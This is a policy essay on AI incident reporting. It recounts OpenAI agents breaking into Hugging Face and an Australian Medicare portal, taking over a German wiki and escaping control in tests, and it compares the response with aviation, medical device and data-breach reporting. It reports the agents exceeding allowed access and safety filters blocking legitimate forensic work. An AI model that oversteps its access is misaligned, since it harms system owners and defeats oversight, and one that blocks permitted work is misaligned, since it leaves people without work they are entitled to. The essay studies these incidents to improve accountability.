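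Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out how the company wants its models to behave. It says Claude should tell the people it works for about rogue behaviour, whether its own or another AI's, without waiting to be asked. Claude can raise concerns about human misconduct with them or refuse to take part, and it can use a reporting channel if someone with the authority to do so has given it one. But for now it should basically rule out reporting people to outsiders without authorisation.

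Anthropic accepts that Claude could, in principle, be justified in reporting severe misconduct to outside parties without authorization if it had exhausted its other options. It doesn't allow this yet because it thinks Claude's judgement isn't good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling reports from an AI.

The false-alarm figures support this caution, since a company's staff can discard a thousand mistaken reports with much less harm than the police would do by acting on them. However, an internal report may go to the person responsible for the misconduct. A developer could reduce this risk by sending some of Claude's reports directly to an outside auditor, who would check the evidence before anyone told the state.

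## How reporting duties have worked in practice

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into an Australian government website and then into the AI platform Hugging Face. The two break-ins are the best tests so far of whether news of an AI incident travels fast enough to be useful. Aviation, medicine and data protection have relied on reporting for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results.

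### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. About 700 of them took part, according to California's legal complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Hugging Face's own staff detected and stopped the attack. On 16 July the company disclosed the attack publicly and said it had reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know whose agents were responsible.

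*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI staff identified an attack on software in the company's own systems on 19 July and began to cancel the affected credentials. The next day they asked Hugging Face to cancel some Hugging Face credentials they had found while investigating. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

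OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. If California's 15-day reporting deadline had applied, the report would have been due by 4 August. Under the 48-hour deadline that the state now proposes, it would have been due by 22 July. No deadline could have produced a report in time to stop the attack, because a developer cannot report an incident before noticing it.

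Hugging Face knew what the intruder had done, and OpenAI had the records that showed who the intruder was. The companies connected this information partly by luck, because OpenAI happened to ask about the right credentials. An office that received reports from both victims and developers could look for such matches deliberately.

Automatic safety filters also hindered Hugging Face's investigation. Its staff wanted to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' filters blocked the work because it contained attack commands, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports. They switched to an open-weight model on their own machines. The filters' designers had presumably been thinking of attackers, but investigators have to show the model the same commands, so blocking them was a wrongful override. OpenAI later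 gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters.

OpenAI's first announcement was incomplete, as early reports usually are. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and said it was notifying the owners of such services. A law requiring only a first report would not have required this disclosure, which is a good argument for the regular updates in the EU's code of practice.

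### The Medicare portal

OpenAI took much longer to report the Australian intrusion. One of its agents was researching medical spending on 18 June US time (early on 19 June in Canberra) when it got past the access controls on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved files that were not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the later events using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

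| Date in Canberra | What happened | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | Up to 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | At least 29 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 1 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 8 |
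| 24 September | The government announces it | 5 |

OpenAI notified the agency 83 days after the intrusion. It took up to 54 days to notice the incident, and then knew about it for at least 29 days before telling the agency. A duty to notify the agency within 48 hours of discovery would have required an email by 14 August, 27 days sooner but still eight weeks after the intrusion. OpenAI would have saved more time by checking its agents' activity as it happened.

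OpenAI found the incident only because it reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. The agent had entered the Medicare portal about three weeks before that attack, so if OpenAI had noticed at the time, it would have had an early warning that its agents might break into outside systems to find information.

The government also lost time. OpenAI wrote to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public and described the problem as a "security vulnerability". Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, and the agency's staff did not confirm the vulnerability until 15 September. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) calls the incident possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, but OpenAI had reported it through a channel that gave no sign of this. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised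 OpenAI for the delay and also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

In this case the delay probably did little harm. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. The late report was still useful, because the agency began to fix the weakness and the minister responsible asked it to move the data to a better-protected site, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent was looking for statistics, but someone malicious could have found and used the same weakness during those 83 days.

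### Incidents outside the reporting laws

California's SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report either intrusion, because neither killed or injured anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this gap a mistake.

No report under SB 53 appears to be publicly known, about these incidents or any others. This is only weak evidence that developers have filed none, because the law keeps the reports confidential and Cal OES will not publish even anonymised totals until 2027.

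A third incident involved a problem that the company knew about but had no clear duty to disclose. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured them, which is narrower than denying that executives had.

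OpenAI also acknowledged that it needed to be more open about such behaviour, and said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The law did lack a clear standard, but a company doesn't need one to tell a website's owners that its agents have taken over the site.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

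California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He alleges that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems. He also alleges that the testing is a public nuisance, legally meaning something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim is for failing to file an incident report.

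Secrecy is still a large part of the complaint. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before the Hugging Face attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He says nobody knows the full extent of the violations because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

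IBTimes UK reports that the complaint also says OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in tests. The office says the company has not answered its detailed questions about those incidents. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the complaint describes OpenAI's response to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

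The figure of 80 is OpenAI's own count of cases of lost control, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks, but it suggests that a narrow reporting duty can miss a lot. A subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, can cover incidents that no reporting law mentions, but officials must first know enough to issue one. Bonta opened his investigation only after the Hugging Face attack had become public.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court might count violations differently, for example by the number of customers misled. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost far more than the penalties. No court has yet ruled on any of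 the allegations.

OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company says it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what went wrong, published technical and independent reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of secrecy, since OpenAI published more than SB 53 required, but it is a less convincing answer to investigators, who need to choose their own questions.

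OpenAI has also asked California to expand SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The expansion would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would address the main cause of delay in both the Hugging Face and Medicare cases. But the definition may be too narrow, because agents that take over a public wiki might not compromise anything confidential.

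The lawsuit could discourage other companies from being open about incidents. OpenAI's own count of incidents is now evidence against it, and a developer that keeps no count has nothing comparable to hand over. It would help to punish concealment more heavily than the incident itself, as California's DMV did when it cited misrepresented safety information as a reason for suspending Cruise's robotaxis.

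### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

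The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report such mistakes. Many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began to collect the reports instead. Through its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), NASA removes identifying details from the reports, looks for hazards and sends out warnings. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

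The Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports, so the protection it offers reporters evidently encourages people to use it. Nobody knows how many crashes it has prevented. Nobody can tell from the reports how common a mistake is, because pilots choose what to report.

Anthropic now reports malicious activity to the Commerce Department, which can take the company's models offline, so the company has a reason to describe borderline cases as harmless. It might report more of them to a separate office without enforcement powers.

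An AI version of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System would probably suit engineers better than companies. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but only a few companies train frontier models, and a report of 700 agents attacking an AI platform would identify the developer even with all names removed. Immunity would also be more dangerous for companies than for pilots. Pilots are on board when they make mistakes, so they have a strong reason to avoid them, whereas a company might use a report as an easy way to escape liability for careless testing.

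An engineer who knew about the German wiki could have used such a channel without confronting the executives. The office receiving the report would need the authority to warn the wiki's owners and would have to avoid revealing who had told it.

Aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident immediately, while the voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) mostly collects near misses that nobody would otherwise hear about. California could likewise require reports of serious incidents and invite confidential reports of smaller ones.

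### Late and missing reports on medical devices

Medical device reports provide evidence of how well companies comply with compulsory reporting. In the United States, manufacturers must normally tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that a device has malfunctioned or may have contributed to a death or serious injury. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 4.4 million reports that the agency received between September 2019 and December 2022.

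Manufacturers sent 71% of the reports on time and 13.5% late. Two-thirds of the late reports arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. The remaining 15.5% of reports had missing or invalid dates, so their timing is unknown. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* says that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but more than half of these had no usable dates.

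Manufacturers seem to report more promptly when the harm is serious. About 7% of death reports were late, compared with 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports, but that still left 1,004 late death reports. However, reports on high-risk devices were late more often than those on low-risk devices, at 22.4% and 6.9% of reports with usable dates.

Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so a regulator that measured delays could fix much of the problem by dealing with a few companies. In frontier AI, the same concentration would make a slow reporter a bigger problem, because one of a handful of developers may hold a large share of the relevant information. Everhart and colleagues could not tell why manufacturers were late or how many patients the delays harmed.

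The FDA's figures also leave out events that nobody reported. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals about problems with medical devices. About 45% said they had encountered a problem, and about 17% said they had ever reported one. The two figures come from partly different sets of surveys, whose results varied widely, but they suggest that most health professionals who see a problem never report it.

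A report can also arrive on time but contain too little information. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined 943 reports on devices that use AI and found so much information missing that the devices' safety was hard to study statistically. SB 53 could lead to the same problem, since it requires only a short description of the incident.

In an editorial published with the study of late reports, other researchers recommended that regulators also search routine health records for signs of harm. An auditor with access to an AI developer's logs could search them in the same way.

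### What data-breach laws achieved

The best evidence that compulsory reporting can reduce harm comes from data-breach laws. California's, which took effect in 2003, was the first in the United States to require companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal information. Other states followed at different times, so researchers could compare identity theft before and after each state adopted a law. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6% on average.

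The effect is modest but plausible. Someone who learns that a thief has their bank details can cancel a card, and a company that would have to tell customers about a breach and face their anger has a reason to protect their data. Notice can help even weeks after the breach, because thieves often take a while to use stolen data.

These laws require notice to the person who can act on it, whereas the AI reporting duties in California, New York and the EU mainly require reports to officials. After an agent has broken into a server, its owner can usually do more with the information than a state office can, because the owner can change the passwords and look for whatever the agent left behind. Lawmakers could require developers to notify both at the same time, at almost no extra cost. Under such a rule, Services Australia would have been entitled to notice in August.

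### What a late report is worth

Reports usually arrive too late to stop a fast attack, as critics of reporting duties rightly say. The report on the Hugging Face attack could not have limited the damage from those two and a half days, whatever the deadline, and most of its value lay in preventing the next attack.

Suppose five developers use the same flawed test environment, and each has a 10% chance per month of an incident that costs outsiders $20 million. After one of them has an incident, the expected loss from the other four is

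4 × 0.1 × $20 million = $8 million a month.

If a warning would lead half of them to fix the flaw at once, each month of delay costs $4 million on average. A report that takes $100,000 of staff time would be well worth the money, even though it doesn't help the first victim. But this depends on someone passing the warning on, since a report that stays in a confidential file at Cal OES does not protect the other four companies.

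Reports of harmless incidents also help officials judge when an order is justified. Suppose officials know of *n* similar incidents, none of which killed anyone, and want to know the highest plausible chance that the next one will. If that chance were *q*, the probability of seeing *n* incidents without a death would be (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Officials can reasonably rule out any value of *q* that makes this probability less than 5%. With eight known incidents, they can rule out only values above about 31%, but with 80 they can rule out any above about 4%.

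More reports can protect a developer from an excessive order as well as support a justified one. Any estimate based on these reports assumes that the incidents are alike. This becomes less true as models improve, so old reports lose their value. The estimate also fails if companies report the harmless incidents and hide the serious ones.

Reporting has worked best where the harm recurs, as when pilots misread the same instruction, or develops slowly enough for the victim to respond, as with stolen bank details. It has also depended on reporters who could detect the problem and had little to fear from admitting it, and on recipients who could act on the reports. OpenAI was at first weakest at detecting the problem, and the law has so far done little to require better monitoring.

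Officials also need a way to learn about incidents that companies miss or conceal. Hugging Face's staff detected the July attack, reporters exposed the takeover of the wiki, and another agency told California's DMV about the part of the crash that Cruise had left out. In the Medicare case, by contrast, OpenAI told the Australian government, which had noticed nothing. Many victims will have weaker security teams than Hugging Face's, so officials can't count on victims to notice incidents.

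When an attack lasts two and a half days, only people already watching the agents or the systems under attack can help. They need the authority to stop the agents immediately and report afterwards, so a developer should not require its engineers to prepare a report first.
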